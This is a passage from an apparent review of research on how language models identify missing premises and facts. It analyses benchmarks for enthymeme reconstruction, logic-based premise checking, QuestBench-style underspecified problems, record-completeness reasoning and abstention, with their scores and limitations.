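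GPT-4o, the best model in the main comparison, averaged an F1 of 49.5 out of 100 on linked arguments and 54.4 on chains of reasoning, where guessing would give about 20. Its scores on chains ranged from 49 to 65 in six of the collections but reached 90 in the seventh, which consists of computer-graphics papers. Gemechu and colleagues attribute the higher score to wrong options that were easier to rule out. The program drew the wrong options at random from the same text, and the graphics papers have 324 argument parts on average, so most of these options were about something else.

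They then removed the options for 95 examples and had two experts judge the answers GPT-4o wrote. Its F1 was 25.8, even though the experts accepted relevant answers that differed from the original. In most of the failures, GPT-4o copied or joined sentences already in the argument instead of naming a missing premise. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so its score is a poor guide to current models. The drop from its score with options is more informative, because the same model did roughly half as well on most kinds of argument when it had to write the answer itself.

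Deleting a sentence from an argument provides a convenient reference answer, but the writer chose to state that sentence. Pastor and Oostdijk (2026), in *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse*, object that the resulting text is not a naturally occurring enthymeme. People tend to leave out premises that they expect the audience to accept already or would prefer not to defend, so these premises are not in the text to be deleted.

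### Checking a premise by proof

A logical test needs no reference answer, since one can add the model's premise to the argument and check whether the conclusion now follows. Feng and Hunter built a pipeline in March 2026 that does this automatically for arguments in English. It has four stages:

1. Writing. A prompt gives the language model DeepSeek v3.2 the stated premise and the claim, and asks for one, two or three short statements that lead from one to the other. It also asks for an unhelpful chain, which ends in something neutral towards the claim or contrary to it.
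2. Parsing. A parser turns each sentence into a graph of who does what to whom, and a translator turns the graph into a formula. The smallest units of the formula are atoms, such as arg1(take, umbrella), where "arg1" marks the thing taken.
3. Matching. A template turns each atom back into a short phrase, such as "take umbrella". An embedding model represents each phrase as a list of numbers, so that phrases with similar meanings get similar lists. If an atom in the claim and its closest match among the premises are more similar than a set threshold, the program replaces both with the same letter. Another model checks whether the two phrases contradict each other, and if they do, one becomes the negation of the other.
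4. Proof. A SAT solver, a program that searches for a way to make a formula true, receives the premises together with the denial of the claim. If it finds no way to make them all true, the claim follows.

In the textbook form of the umbrella argument, r is "the weather report predicts rain" and u is "you should take an umbrella". The solver can make r true and u false, so u does not follow from r. Adding the bridging conditional "if r then u" rules out this case, so u then follows.

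Ordinary sentences take more steps. Suppose DeepSeek writes "Rain makes carrying an umbrella sensible". This sentence contains the atom arg1(carry, umbrella), and the claim contains the atom arg1(take, umbrella). The phrases "carry umbrella" and "take umbrella" are probably similar enough for the program to give them the same letter, x₂. If we leave out the other atoms, the premises are x₁, for the forecast, and x₂, and the claim is x₂. The solver cannot make both premises true and the claim false, so the claim follows.

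But it would also follow without the forecast. The translator turns a sentence that has no negation into atoms joined by "and". A claim of this kind follows from such premises whenever each of its atoms has a match among them, even if no match comes from the stated premise. A sentence that only rewords the claim will therefore pass. A missing premise should avoid this trivial kind of sufficiency, where it entails the conclusion by itself.

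The prompt tells DeepSeek not to repeat the claim. But the March study has no run where the solver receives the new sentences without the stated premise, so it does not show how often that premise made a difference.

### Results of the two pipeline studies

Feng and Hunter ran the pipeline on Habernal and colleagues' arguments and on the collection of stories that BART was trained on. In one story, Jane, who teaches piano, spends the morning sipping coffee and reading a book. The dataset supplies the premise that none of her students had a lesson that day. For each dataset, the table shows how often the solver found that the claim followed in 250 items where it should.

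| Premise added | Stories | Arguments |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.6% | 27.6% |
| The dataset's own premise | 52.0% | 29.2% |
| One generated step | 62.4% | 48.0% |
| Two generated steps | 66.0% | 49.6% |
| Three generated steps | 71.6% | 56.0% |

These figures measure recall, so a program that always answered "it follows" would get 100%. Feng and Hunter therefore also tested the solver on an equal mix of helpful and unhelpful chains. With three steps, the best F1 for recognizing that a claim follows was 0.67 on the stories and 0.58 on the arguments, while always answering "it follows" would score 0.67. The pipeline was better at recognizing that a claim does not follow, with best scores of 0.75 on the stories and 0.72 on the arguments. Those scores held steady as the chains grew longer, which suggests that the extra sentences did not make everything follow.

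*Identifying Implicit Premises for Logical Reconstruction of Argument Graphs* (Feng and Hunter, August 2026) used a harder dataset, the Microtext corpus, which contains 112 short argumentative texts. Experts divided the texts into 576 segments and marked which segments support or attack which others. The test used 420 pairs of segments, split equally among supporting, attacking and unrelated pairs.

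This time the prompt also told DeepSeek whether the claim was supposed to follow from the premise or contradict it. The study therefore tests whether a model can write the missing premise when told how the claim and the given premise are related, not whether it can notice that a premise is needed. DeepSeek wrote no premises for the unrelated pairs.

One of the arguments is that landfills are a bad way to handle our trash because they produce a lot of odor. When asked for a single premise, DeepSeek wrote "Odor is a negative environmental impact", which is sensible. When asked for a chain of six premises, it started with odor indicating poor decomposition, then went through harmful gases, air pollution and human health to inadequate waste management. Someone could make the original argument just because they dislike the smell, without believing any of these six premises.

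The solver's peak accuracy in sorting the pairs into the three classes was 42.6% with no added premise and 51.2% with one. Guessing would give 33.3%. With longer chains, accuracy peaked at 55.5% after four steps. With only the first step of a chain, it was 42.6%, the same as with no added premise. The next table gives precision and recall for each class with one step and with five.

| Relation | Precision, one step | Precision, five steps | Recall, one step | Recall, five steps |
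|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supports | 0.44 | 0.51 | 0.34 | 0.51 |
| Attacks | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.31 | 0.52 |
| Unrelated | 0.39 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.63 |

These scores are modest for a test in which the premises already reflect the right answer. Since only the related pairs received premises, a program could have identified every unrelated pair by checking whether a premise was present. The pipeline probably loses much of what DeepSeek wrote when it converts the sentences into formulas. Feng and Hunter also discarded the last of the six steps because it often just repeated the claim.

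### How much the matching threshold contributes

In the first row of the March table, where no premise was added, the solver still found that the claim followed in about half of the stories and more than a quarter of the arguments. That is hard to explain if the missing premise is what completes the proof. Only the matching step, which treated different phrases as the same, could have closed those gaps.

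The second row supports the same conclusion. Adding the dataset's own premise, which people had written or chosen as the correct one, raised the count by six items out of 250 on the stories and four on the arguments. A single sentence from DeepSeek added 51 on the arguments. This larger gain probably came from DeepSeek having seen the claim and used words close to it, which helped the matching step. DeepSeek's premises are unlikely to have been that much better than the human ones.

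Similarity is also a poor substitute for entailment because it is symmetric. Feng and Hunter give the example of "a tiger is walking in the cage" and "a tiger is moving". The relevant phrases have a similarity of 0.85, above the example's threshold of 0.6, so the program merges them and correctly finds that the second sentence follows from the first. But it would also merge them if the sentences were reversed, and would wrongly find that a tiger is walking because it is moving.

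The premises do contribute something, since accuracy in the August study rose as the chains grew longer even though the thresholds stayed fixed. An unhelpful chain of the same length is a reasonable control, and the March scores on those chains did not get worse. But neither study distinguishes a premise that supplies the missing step from one that restates the claim.

*Pairwise Logical Selection of Enthymeme Completions under Semantic-Link Uncertainty* (Feng and Bikakis, 2026) reports a stricter test of the March method, using all 444 test items from Habernal and colleagues' dataset. The method selected the correct warrant in 33 items and failed or selected the wrong one in 26. In the other 385, the two warrants tied because the solver reached the same verdict on both. Counting each tie as half a point, the method scored 50.8%, about the same as random guessing.

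They also compared two newer methods that use the same formulas but link phrases in the premises to phrases in the claim differently. One uses the single most confident link for each phrase, and the other averages over many possible combinations of links. Averaging raised the share of correct choices from 20.1% to 50.9%, mostly by breaking ties, but it was right on only about 52% of the items that had been tied. So the linking method largely determines whether the solver picks a premise, but has little effect on whether the pick is correct.

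A small language model that read the sentences directly, with no parsing or proof, chose the correct warrant 70.1% of the time. Feng and Bikakis still defend the logical method because it records every formula and link behind a decision. This helps anyone who wants to see why a premise passed, but it would be more useful if the proof depended less on which phrases the program happened to match.

### Recovering the premises of moral arguments

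Kierans, Dutt and colleagues (2026), in *Can language models reconstruct a moral argument?*, took arguments from three *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy* articles on ethical theory, where specialists had already laid them out with some care. They had a model extract each argument as a list of premises with a conclusion, and kept the roughly two-thirds that passed expert review. Along with the passage, the questions give either the conclusion or the premises and ask for the other.

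The conclusion of one argument is that deception and promise-breaking are wrong even when they cause no pain. Its reference premises are that false belief is bad in itself, that deceiving people and breaking promises cause false beliefs or are attempts to cause them, and that acts with intrinsically bad results are wrong unless something overrides this. The last premise is unstated in the passage, which moves from "bad" to "ought not" without giving a general rule. Most of the rest is in the passage, and the prompt calls for premises "based directly on the text", so the task only partly involves supplying missing premises.

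An LLM judge compared twelve models' answers to the reference lists, and the models' F1 scores ranged from 0.39 to 0.51. Every model recovered premises better than conclusions, by about 0.08 on average. Kierans and colleagues suspected that the low scores reflected the format of the answers more than the models' reasoning, and ran follow-up experiments on five models.

Telling the model how many premises the argument uses was the most effective change. It raised Claude Opus 4.5's score on the premise questions from 0.51 to 0.66, and DeepSeek V4 Pro's from 0.52 to 0.68. Part of the gain comes from how F1 is calculated. If an argument has three reference premises and a model lists six, including those three, its precision is 0.5 and its recall is 1, for an F1 of 0.67. If it listed only those three, its F1 would be 1.

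How much to discount the original scores depends on what the extra premises were. A model should not lose marks for dividing the premises differently, since an annotator could easily have written two of the reference premises as one. But people who ask what an argument is missing do not know how many premises are missing either, so if the model gives them six candidates and three are irrelevant, they have to work out which ones matter.

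Another follow-up removed the passage, but only from the questions about conclusions. Scores barely fell and often rose, by 0.13 to 0.27 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and Kierans and colleagues infer that the models had already learned these well-known arguments. The experiment doesn't show whether a model could supply the premises without a text to take them from, which is the more relevant question here. A third change, adding a short explanation of what counts as an argument, raised the scores of three models by 0.07 to 0.11 when the prompt also named the theory.

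The benchmark is a first attempt, and Kierans and colleagues acknowledge its limits. One model extracted all the reference answers, a single annotator approved them, and the LLM judge agreed only moderately with a human grader (a kappa of 0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). Nobody has yet given the questions to people, so it is hard to tell whether a score of 0.5 reflects a weakness in the models or the difficulty of matching someone else's list.

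### When people disagree about the premise

People would probably score well below perfect, because they often disagree about what an argument leaves out. Pastor and Oostdijk collected 1,482 tweets about COVID-19 and immigration and had at least three people annotate each one independently. The annotators decided whether the tweet left a premise or conclusion unstated, split its argument into parts, and wrote out the missing premise or conclusion.

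Other studies have measured agreement on related judgments. The alpha, kappa and tau statistics in the table are only roughly comparable, but for each, 1 means perfect agreement and values near 0 mean little or none.

| Study | What people judged | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Chakrabarty and colleagues | Whether a generated premise is plausible | alpha 0.56 |
| Pastor and Oostdijk | Whether a tweet leaves part of its argument unstated | alpha 0.52 |
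| Gemechu and colleagues | Whether GPT-4o's answer is correct and relevant | kappa 0.44 |
| Stahl and colleagues | Whether a deletion makes an argument less sufficient | tau 0.25 |

In *Annotating Implicit Reasoning in Arguments with Causal Links* (2021), three experts rated 100 premises that other annotators had written and judged only 45 to be high quality. The experts' agreement was moderate, with an alpha of 0.44.

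None of these figures measures how often two people independently write the same premise. The closest figure comes from an older collection of online debates. According to Pastor and Oostdijk, the premises that different annotators wrote for the same gap shared 32% of their words. Habernal and colleagues reported no agreement figure for their warrants.

Some of the disagreement comes from unclear instructions. When Pastor and Oostdijk were developing their guidelines, agreement among three students started at an alpha of 0.02, barely better than chance. Agreement rose to 0.45 after the researchers required the students to write out the argument part by part and defined more narrowly which topics the missing part could concern. It then fell to 0.31 on the last set of tweets, where one student's work had become careless. Fatigue is common in this kind of work, and most of the annotators in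 the main study found more than two hours a day excruciating.

Other disagreements would remain under any instructions. In one of Pastor and Oostdijk's examples, a speaker refuses the COVID vaccine, saying they want to have children someday. Pastor and Oostdijk supply the premise that vaccines cause infertility. A more charitable reader might instead supply the premise that vaccines could affect fertility, or that nobody has yet ruled this out. All three premises make sense of what the speaker said, but the first attributes a false belief to the speaker and the last only caution.

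Pastor and Oostdijk require that the completed argument entail its conclusion, but they recognize that adding "if the stated premises are true, then the conclusion is true" always achieves this. They therefore also ask annotators to fit the argument to a recognizable scheme. One tweet argues that the vaccine's effect on infection was unproven because Birx, who was a White House coronavirus adviser, says so. The scheme for arguments from a person's knowledge includes the premise that Birx is in a position to know about vaccines, which a skeptic can investigate. Schemes help people agree on the type of premise to look for, but they don't determine how strong it should be.

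Grading a model against one reference answer is therefore risky. On a standard measure of word overlap with Habernal and colleagues' reference premises, Chakrabarty and colleagues' system scored only about 11 out of 100, although crowdworkers found more than half of its premises plausible. An argument from another of the study's test sets is that doctors or pharmacists should counsel patients before prescribing the morning-after pill, because it has a number of side effects. The reference premise is that physicians and pharmacists inform people about side effects, while BART generated the premise that the side effects can be very serious. A grader with only the reference would mark BART's answer wrong, but the argument arguably needs both premises, since counseling is justified only if it covers the side effects and they are more than trivial.

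One remedy is to keep several people's answers. Pastor and Oostdijk publish all their annotators' reconstructions. In preliminary experiments, models trained on all the labels detected enthymemes better than models trained only on the majority label, and the improvement was largest on the tweets annotators disagreed about most. The same approach could give graders a range of acceptable premises for each argument. But because the annotators could not ask the people who wrote the tweets, it would still not show which premise each writer had in mind.

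## Logic, planning and arithmetic problems with one fact withheld

A researcher who builds a problem can know exactly which fact it lacks, whereas nobody can check which premise the writer of a tweet had in mind. The researcher starts with a problem that has one answer, removes a fact, and confirms that the remaining facts allow more than one answer. A program can then check every fact a model might ask for and list the ones that would determine the answer. A grader no longer has to compare the model's wording with someone else's or decide whether a premise is plausible.

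A model can name a correct missing fact that differs from the one the researcher removed. Suppose a problem gives the length of a rectangle and asks for its perimeter. Most people would ask for the width, but the area would also work. Either one, together with the length, determines the perimeter, so a fair test has to accept both.

### Defining the missing fact

Li, Kim and Wang (2025), in *QuestBench*, treat such problems as constraint satisfaction problems, which have five parts:

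- X, a set of variables;
- D, the values that each variable could take;
- C, the constraints, which are statements linking the variables;
- A, the assignments, which are the values already given;
- y, the target variable, whose value the user wants.

In their simplest example, Janet had some eggs and ate one, and the user asks how many she has now. Let x₀ be the number she started with, x₁ the number she ate and y the number left. The problem gives one constraint, y = x₀ − x₁, and one assignment, x₁ = 1.

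A variable is known if the assignments give its value or if the assignments and constraints together imply it. So x₁ is known, but the target y is not, because Janet has 4 eggs left if she started with 5 and 11 if she started with 12. A problem is underspecified when its target is not known.

A set of variables is sufficient if learning all their values would determine the target. Here {x₀} is sufficient because y = x₀ − 1, but {x₁} is not, because the user has already given that value and y is still unknown. Asking for both would work but waste a question, so Li and colleagues look for the smallest sufficient set. If it contains a single variable, they call the problem 1-sufficient, and one good question is enough to solve it.

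This is close to the idea of a sufficient premise, except that the model has to ask for the missing fact rather than supply it. In Ravi's case, it would have to ask when the 9:10 arrives, not state that it arrives at 9:40. The definition also avoids the problem of bridging conditionals, because a model can only ask for the value of a variable. The nearest equivalent to a bridging conditional would be to ask for the target itself ("How many eggs does Janet have now?"), which isn't among the options for the egg problem.

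### The four QuestBench datasets

QuestBench is a multiple-choice test in which the model picks a question to ask. It has four parts.

Logic-Q contains 1,150 problems about an imaginary person called Alice. As a small example, suppose the rules are that Alice is pleasant if she is calm and smart, and calm if she is pleasant and smart. The user says that Alice is smart and asks whether she is pleasant. The right question to ask in return is whether she is calm. If she is, she must be pleasant by the first rule. If she isn't, she can't be pleasant, because the second rule would then make her calm. To build the real problems, Li and colleagues searched for every combination of facts that would prove the target conclusion true or false. They then looked for two combinations, one proving it true and one proving it false, that differed in only one fact, and withheld that fact.

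Planning-Q contains 7,500 problems about stacking blocks. The model is given part of the starting arrangement and must find the shortest series of moves to a goal. If the goal is to put block b on block a, for instance, the plan may depend on whether block d is on top of b. In some problems, every possible starting arrangement leads to the same plan, so the right choice is "No questions needed". These problems test whether a model asks a question when it doesn't need to.

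GSM-Q and GSME-Q are sets of grade-school math problems, the first in words and the second in equations. Human annotators translated each word problem into variables and equations, and Li and colleagues discarded any that the annotators found ambiguous. The annotators' instructions included the example of a quantity of eggs that "increases by 200%", which could mean that it doubles or triples.

Li and colleagues measure difficulty by the number of variables, the number of constraints, and the depth of a backward search. Such a search starts at the target, finds the constraints that mention it, then moves to the other variables in those constraints, and so on. The fourth measure is the expected number of random guesses before hitting a correct question. With |X| options, of which s are correct, it is

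(|X| + 1) / (s + 1).

The formula comes from guessing the options in a random order. The s correct options divide the list into s + 1 stretches, and each wrong option is equally likely to fall in any of them. An average of (|X| − s) / (s + 1) wrong options therefore come before the first correct one, and adding one for the correct guess gives the formula. The egg problem has three options (no question, x₀ and x₁) and only x₀ is correct, so the expected number of guesses is 4/2 = 2. This number averages 6.1 for the logic problems and 18.5 for the planning problems.

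### Results from 2024 and early 2025

Li and colleagues ran their tests between June 2024 and March 2025, so the scores are for models that companies have since replaced. The table gives the percentage of problems for which each model chose a correct question when the prompt contained no worked examples.

| | Logic | Planning | Equations | Word problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 49.9 | 42.3 | 98.0 | 91.3 |
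| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 37.4 | 47.3 | 96.7 | 84.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 30.1 | 7.5 | 94.7 | 91.3 |
| GPT-4o | 27.4 | 24.5 | 96.7 | 86.8 |
| Search program, up to depth 10 | 99.8 | 93.9 | 100 | 100 |

Even then, the models got nearly all the mathematics problems right, but those problems are small, averaging 3.5 variables against 38 in the logic problems. An ordinary search program found a correct question in almost every logic problem, so a lack of correct questions doesn't explain the models' low scores.

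In logic, accuracy tended to fall as each of the four measures of difficulty rose, as one would expect if the models were searching through the rules. In planning, o1-preview's accuracy had almost no correlation with search depth (0.01) but fell clearly as the expected number of guesses rose (−0.54). Li and colleagues suggest that some models were guessing or checking the options one at a time. The second correlation fits this explanation, since a guesser does worse when fewer of the options are correct, but it is only weak evidence.

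### Solving a problem and asking the right question

A model might choose a bad question just because it can't do the underlying logic. To test this, Li and colleagues restored the missing fact and asked the models to solve the completed problems. They then recalculated each model's question-asking score using only the problems it had solved.

This helped in planning, where the highest score after filtering was 53.8%, for Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, up from 47.3%. Li and colleagues did not include o1-preview in this comparison. In logic, the scores hardly changed, and no model gained more than about one percentage point. Li and colleagues conclude that reasoning ability may be necessary for asking good questions but is not enough.

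The logic result is weaker evidence than it looks, because the filter removed almost no problems. The completed problems have yes-or-no answers, and most incomplete problems can be completed in more than one way. A model passed the filter on a problem if it got at least one completed version right. With three versions, a model guessing at random would pass seven times in eight. Gemma 2 2B, a very small model, chose a correct question in 0.1% of the logic problems but passed the filter on 1,101 of the 1,150.

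Newer results support the conclusion better. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) extended the logic problems and tested GPT-5, Gemini 3 Flash and several open models. The models answered correctly when they received all the missing values, but often failed when they had to work out which values to request. This difference makes sense. To solve a complete problem, a model only needs to find one line of reasoning that reaches the answer. To find the missing fact, it has to check that the target would be settled whether the fact were true or false.

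Li and colleagues also tested whether models detect that a problem is incomplete. They mixed complete and incomplete problems and told the models to solve each one or reply "not sure". In planning, 41.8% of the problems were incomplete, but GPT-4o replied "not sure" to only 0.7% of all the planning problems, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking to 1.4% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 4.6%. The models usually gave a plan even when the starting arrangement was unclear, at least when they had to answer without reasoning first.

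Detecting that a fact was missing correlated only weakly with choosing the right question to ask, at 0.09 in logic, 0.11 in planning, and 0.26 to 0.29 in mathematics. The planning result is weak evidence because models almost never replied "not sure" there, so they couldn't differ much in how well they used that reply. But the correlation was just as low in logic, where models did use it. A benchmark that only counts how often a model declines to answer therefore doesn't measure whether the model can identify what is missing.

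### Problems with several missing facts

Real requests often lack more than one fact. Li and colleagues argue that their scores are an upper limit for such cases, because a problem missing several facts becomes a 1-sufficient problem once the model has asked for all but one. Huang and colleagues tested such cases directly. They built problems with k from 1 to 4, where k is the size of the smallest set of variables that is certain to determine the target.

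Suppose someone is thinking of an animal that can swim, and the only options are a shark, a dolphin, a penguin and a turtle. Knowing whether it has gills identifies the shark, knowing whether it lays eggs separates the dolphin from the penguin and the turtle, and knowing whether it has feathers separates the penguin from the turtle. No two of these facts are enough in every case, so k is 3. If the animal is a shark, the first answer is enough, but the asker can't know that in advance.

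In the logic problems, the models called an incomplete problem complete only 0.6% of the time. But all of these problems lacked at least one fact, so a model that called every problem incomplete would never have made this mistake. The models were poor at judging how many facts were missing. When two or more were missing, they gave the right number less than half the time. When exactly two were missing, they guessed too low more than four times as often as too high.

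Choosing the facts was harder still. No model picked exactly the right set in more than 40% of the problems with two missing facts, or in more than 20% of those with three. Telling the models how many facts to pick helped only a little. But the equation problems were too easy to be useful even with several values missing, so Huang and colleagues wrote a more complicated version. The difference Li and colleagues found between logic and simple arithmetic therefore persisted in a newer generation of models, although companies have since released stronger ones.

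When the models could ask one question at a time, an unhelpful first question did little harm. For 12 of 14 models, conversations where only the second question was useful ended with enough information almost as often as those where the first question was useful, with a gap of no more than five percentage points. A bigger problem was that models stopped asking too soon. The prompt for these conversations warned the models that the facts were insufficient and told them to ask before answering, so the results show how well models look for missing facts once told that some are missing.

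Huang and colleagues also read the reasoning that models wrote before their first question. Models that mentioned a larger share of the relevant variables were more likely to end up with enough information, even if their first question was poor. After controlling for other factors, the researchers found almost no relation between success and merely writing that more information was needed. This is some of the clearest evidence that recognizing a gap is different from identifying what is missing.

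### Asking without a list of options

QuestBench and the logic problems that followed it give the model the names of all the variables, which makes the missing fact easier to identify. Someone who asks a chatbot for help with a tax return doesn't list everything that might matter. In *MIRA-Math*, Al Bateh and Saab (2026) generated 2,310 mathematics problems of 22 types without such a list, each lacking exactly one fact, and had the models ask for it in their own words.

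A second model, GPT-4o mini, held the missing fact and supplied it only if the tested model's request matched it. In one type of problem, each number in a sequence depends on earlier ones, and the tested model saw the rule and the first number but not the second. GPT-4o mini gave the second number if asked for it, but declined a generic request for help with the sequence because that request would fit any problem.

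The model could try again after a refusal until it ran out of requests. Once it had the fact, it still had to solve the problem. The table shows how often each model obtained the missing fact, how often it then gave the right answer, and how often it did both, in tests without worked examples.

| Model | Obtained the fact | Right answer once it had the fact | Right answer overall |
|---|---|---|---|
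| Gemma-4 | 81% | 91% | 74% |
| GPT-5.1 | 80% | 86% | 69% |
| Grok-4.20 | 77% | 65% | 50% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 87% | 56% | 49% |
| GPT-4o mini | 79% | 31% | 25% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 61% | 5% | 3% |

GPT-4o mini obtained the withheld fact almost exactly as often as GPT-5.1 but was far worse at using it. Gemini 2.5 Flash was the best at asking but only fourth overall. In QuestBench, models could often solve problems without being able to find what was missing, while some models here could find what was missing but not solve the problem. Together, these results are good evidence that the two abilities are separate and that a final answer is a poor measure of either.

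The stronger models still failed to get the missing fact in about a fifth of the problems. In one example, a model realized that a rate was missing from a chain of states, but kept asking for the wrong rate until its requests ran out. Some of the other failures may have occurred because the second model, which judged whether requests matched the missing fact, rejected a good one. Including four worked examples in the prompt didn't help overall. Al Bateh and Saab suspect that models copied the requests in the examples instead of looking at what their own problem lacked.

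A missing number is also unusually easy to notice, because the reader can often see where it should be. *Ask, Condition or Abstain* (2026) tested models on 274 altered problems, and several handled missing numbers better than weakened conditions or changed qualifiers.

### Proofs with missing axioms

The missing premise can also be a general statement instead of a value. Yang, Chen and Sattler (2026) studied this in *Large Language Model for OWL Proofs*. People use OWL, the Web Ontology Language, to write formal statements about categories, such as that every graduate is a student. These statements are called axioms, and a collection of them is an ontology. The main test of missing axioms used Snomed CT, a medical ontology with more than 350,000 axioms.

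For each conclusion, Yang and colleagues found a justification, a set of axioms that proves the conclusion but no longer does if any axiom is removed. They removed one to four of these axioms, translated the rest into English and gave them to OpenAI's o4-mini. The model had to say whether the axioms were enough to prove the conclusion and, in a separate task, pick out the remaining axioms that belonged to the proof.

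On the first task, o4-mini could usually tell whether a proof was missing axioms. Its F1 was about 0.93 however many were missing. Half the sets were complete, so giving the same answer every time would score at most 0.67. On the second task, o4-mini had more trouble identifying the proof's remaining axioms as more were removed, and the overlap between its choices and the correct axioms fell by up to 38%.

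Yang and colleagues did not ask for the missing axiom, and the answers would have been harder to grade than in the egg problem. Suppose the axioms are that every A is a B, every B is a C and every C is a D, and the conclusion is that every A is a D. If the second axiom is removed, "every B is a C" repairs the proof, but so does the weaker premise "every A is a C". "Every A is a D" also repairs it, by assuming the conclusion. After an axiom is deleted, a grader can objectively check whether a proposed premise is sufficient, for example with a reasoning program, but several premises can pass. QuestBench avoids this problem because models name a variable and leave its value to the user.

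### When the missing premise is that a record is complete

Some arguments depend on the evidence being complete. A person looks through a list of conference papers, finds no title containing a certain phrase, and concludes that the conference published no such paper. The conclusion follows only if the list includes every paper. People rarely state this premise, though a doctor relies on it when finding no allergy in a patient's notes, as does a clerk when failing to find a name on a register.

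Min, Edemacu and colleagues (2026), in *When Absence Is Evidence*, tested whether models can tell when this premise holds. They wrote 2,500 matched pairs of examples. The two examples in a pair have the same question and facts, with the item in question absent from both, and differ only in how the text describes the record. In one pair, three paper titles come from either "the master index" of the proceedings or "the highlights digest". The correct answer is that there was no such paper if the titles come from the master index, but "unknown" if they come from the digest, since a digest leaves things out.

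The second record is partial, like the digest, in half of the pairs, and complete but too narrow in the other half, such as a full index of the main track when the question covers all tracks. Some records are explicitly described as complete or partial, others use a paraphrase, and others only imply it through the name of the source. In a last group, the text mentions a complete record without identifying the list shown as that record.

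Over-closure means answering "no" when the record doesn't justify it, and under-closure means answering "unknown" when the record does justify "no". A model that always said "unknown" would never over-close but would under-close every time "no" was justified, so the complete member of each pair works much like an answerable twin. Min and colleagues tried seven kinds of prompt on three small models. Each cell gives the over-closure rate followed by the under-closure rate, in percent.

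| Prompt | Qwen3.5-9B | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemma-4-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 37 / 22 | 41 / 12 | 76 / 1 |
| Rule | 27 / 13 | 13 / 20 | 45 / 5 |
| Rule, with reasoning | 28 / 4 | 12 / 8 | 25 / 5 |
| Rule, "unknown" if in doubt | 13 / 31 | 12 / 22 | 31 / 7 |
| Rule, with a second check | 9 / 42 | 17 / 13 | 52 / 2 |
| Form about coverage | 20 / 14 | 13 / 11 | 56 / 2 |
| Form, with reasoning | 25 / 4 | 18 / 7 | 40 / 2 |

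The "rule" tells the model to answer "no" only if the evidence is complete for the exact scope of the question. This supplies the missing premise and leaves the model to check whether it is true. The rule helped all three models, and reasoning helped them further, but considerable errors remained. In Qwen, an instruction to choose "unknown" when in doubt mostly replaced one type of error with the other, as over-closure fell from 27% to 13% while under-closure rose from 13% to 31%.

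The models did worst on partial records when the text only implied that they were partial. In the four main prompt conditions, they were right on 82% to 100% of the implicitly complete records but only 0% to 28% of the implicitly partial ones. They treated a highlights digest much like a master index. Claude Haiku 4.5 with the rule and reasoning got both members right in every complete–partial pair when the text stated whether the record was complete, but in only 15% of pairs when the text implied it. The models could therefore apply the premise that a record was complete when the text stated it, but they usually failed to infer from a source's name that the premise was false.

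The form in the last two rows comes closest to testing whether a model can name the premise. The model has to write down what the question covers, what the evidence covers, and whether the evidence covers everything the question does. Min and colleagues looked for the earliest mistake in each wrong form filled in without reasoning, and most often found it in the description of what the evidence covers (45% to 72% of cases, depending on the model). Nobody tested whether the models would say unprompted that the conclusion depends on a complete record, and a bare "unknown" doesn't show that they had thought of it.

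A reader might reasonably doubt that a "system of record" listing three titles from an invented conference is complete, so Min and colleagues repeated the test with real conference proceedings and drug labels. For the proceedings, the models saw the full title indexes of two collections, the full index of only one, or a selection of titles from both. With the rule and reasoning, Claude Haiku 4.5 was right in all of the cases with both indexes and 98% of those with one, but only 28% of those with a selection. Gemma's figures were 100%, 94% and 3%, and Qwen's were 89%, nearly 100% and 67%.

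Invented text thus does not fully explain the difficulty with partial records, although the degree of difficulty varies a great deal between models. Larger models may do better. The same check would be worth making for the logic problems, where a user's question is already divided into rules and variables. Human annotators had to divide QuestBench's mathematics problems this way by hand before they could withhold a variable, and a model helping a real user has to do this alone.

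## Whether refusals identify what is missing

A model can also decline to answer an incomplete problem. Many benchmarks measure how often models decline when they should, but most give the same credit for a bare "I don't know" as for naming the missing fact.

### One score for every kind of refusal

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) combines 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. In one example, someone whose dog has been prescribed 5 mg/kg of prednisone asks how much to give her. The answer depends on the dog's weight, which the question leaves out. The benchmark counts any reply that refrains from answering directly as abstention. "I don't know", "How much does she weigh?" and "The dose depends on her weight" would therefore all count, although only the last two identify the missing information.

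The benchmark also mixes different reasons for abstaining. Some questions lack context or leave the user's intention unclear. Others rest on a false assumption, depend on personal opinion, concern events after the model's training, or have no known answer. Nobody could supply a missing premise for a question that science has not settled, so the overall score is a poor measure of how well models identify missing premises. For the mathematics and science questions, Kirichenko and colleagues deleted everything before the final question. This would reduce QuestBench's egg problem to "How many eggs does Janet have now?", which lacks too much information for a model to pick out a single missing fact.

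A small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, judges each reply with a "yes" or a "no", and its verdicts were 88% accurate on a human-labelled sample. Researchers still use this method. *AbstentionOPSD* (November 2026) reproduces the judge's prompt, which requires a one-word answer. The prompt also includes whether the model should have abstained, which could sway the verdict in doubtful cases.

*AgentAbstain* (2026), a test for AI agents that carry out tasks, accepts a refusal, a request for clarification or a warning about the problem, but fails an agent that stops silently. This happened in 17.8% of the runs that called for abstention. The stated reason for failing these agents is that silence gives the user nothing to act on. A bare "I don't know" passes, although it gives the user hardly more to act on.

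With those reservations, the 2025 results were poor. The 20 models that Kirichenko and colleagues tested abstained almost perfectly on one set of questions with unknown answers, but almost never on one set of medical questions. Larger models did barely better than small ones. In the two cases the researchers compared, training models to reason at length before answering lowered abstention by 24% on average. These models often invented the missing context, or expressed uncertainty in their reasoning and then gave a definite answer.

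Companies have since replaced all of these models, but Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, found the same effect of reasoning training in small and medium-sized open models, even with a prompt that warned of missing information. They also tested 83 people, who did better than the reasoning models at recognizing unanswerable questions. After choosing "Not definitively answerable", the participants had to type what was missing, whereas a judge gave only a yes-or-no verdict on the models' responses.

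### When the right answer disappears

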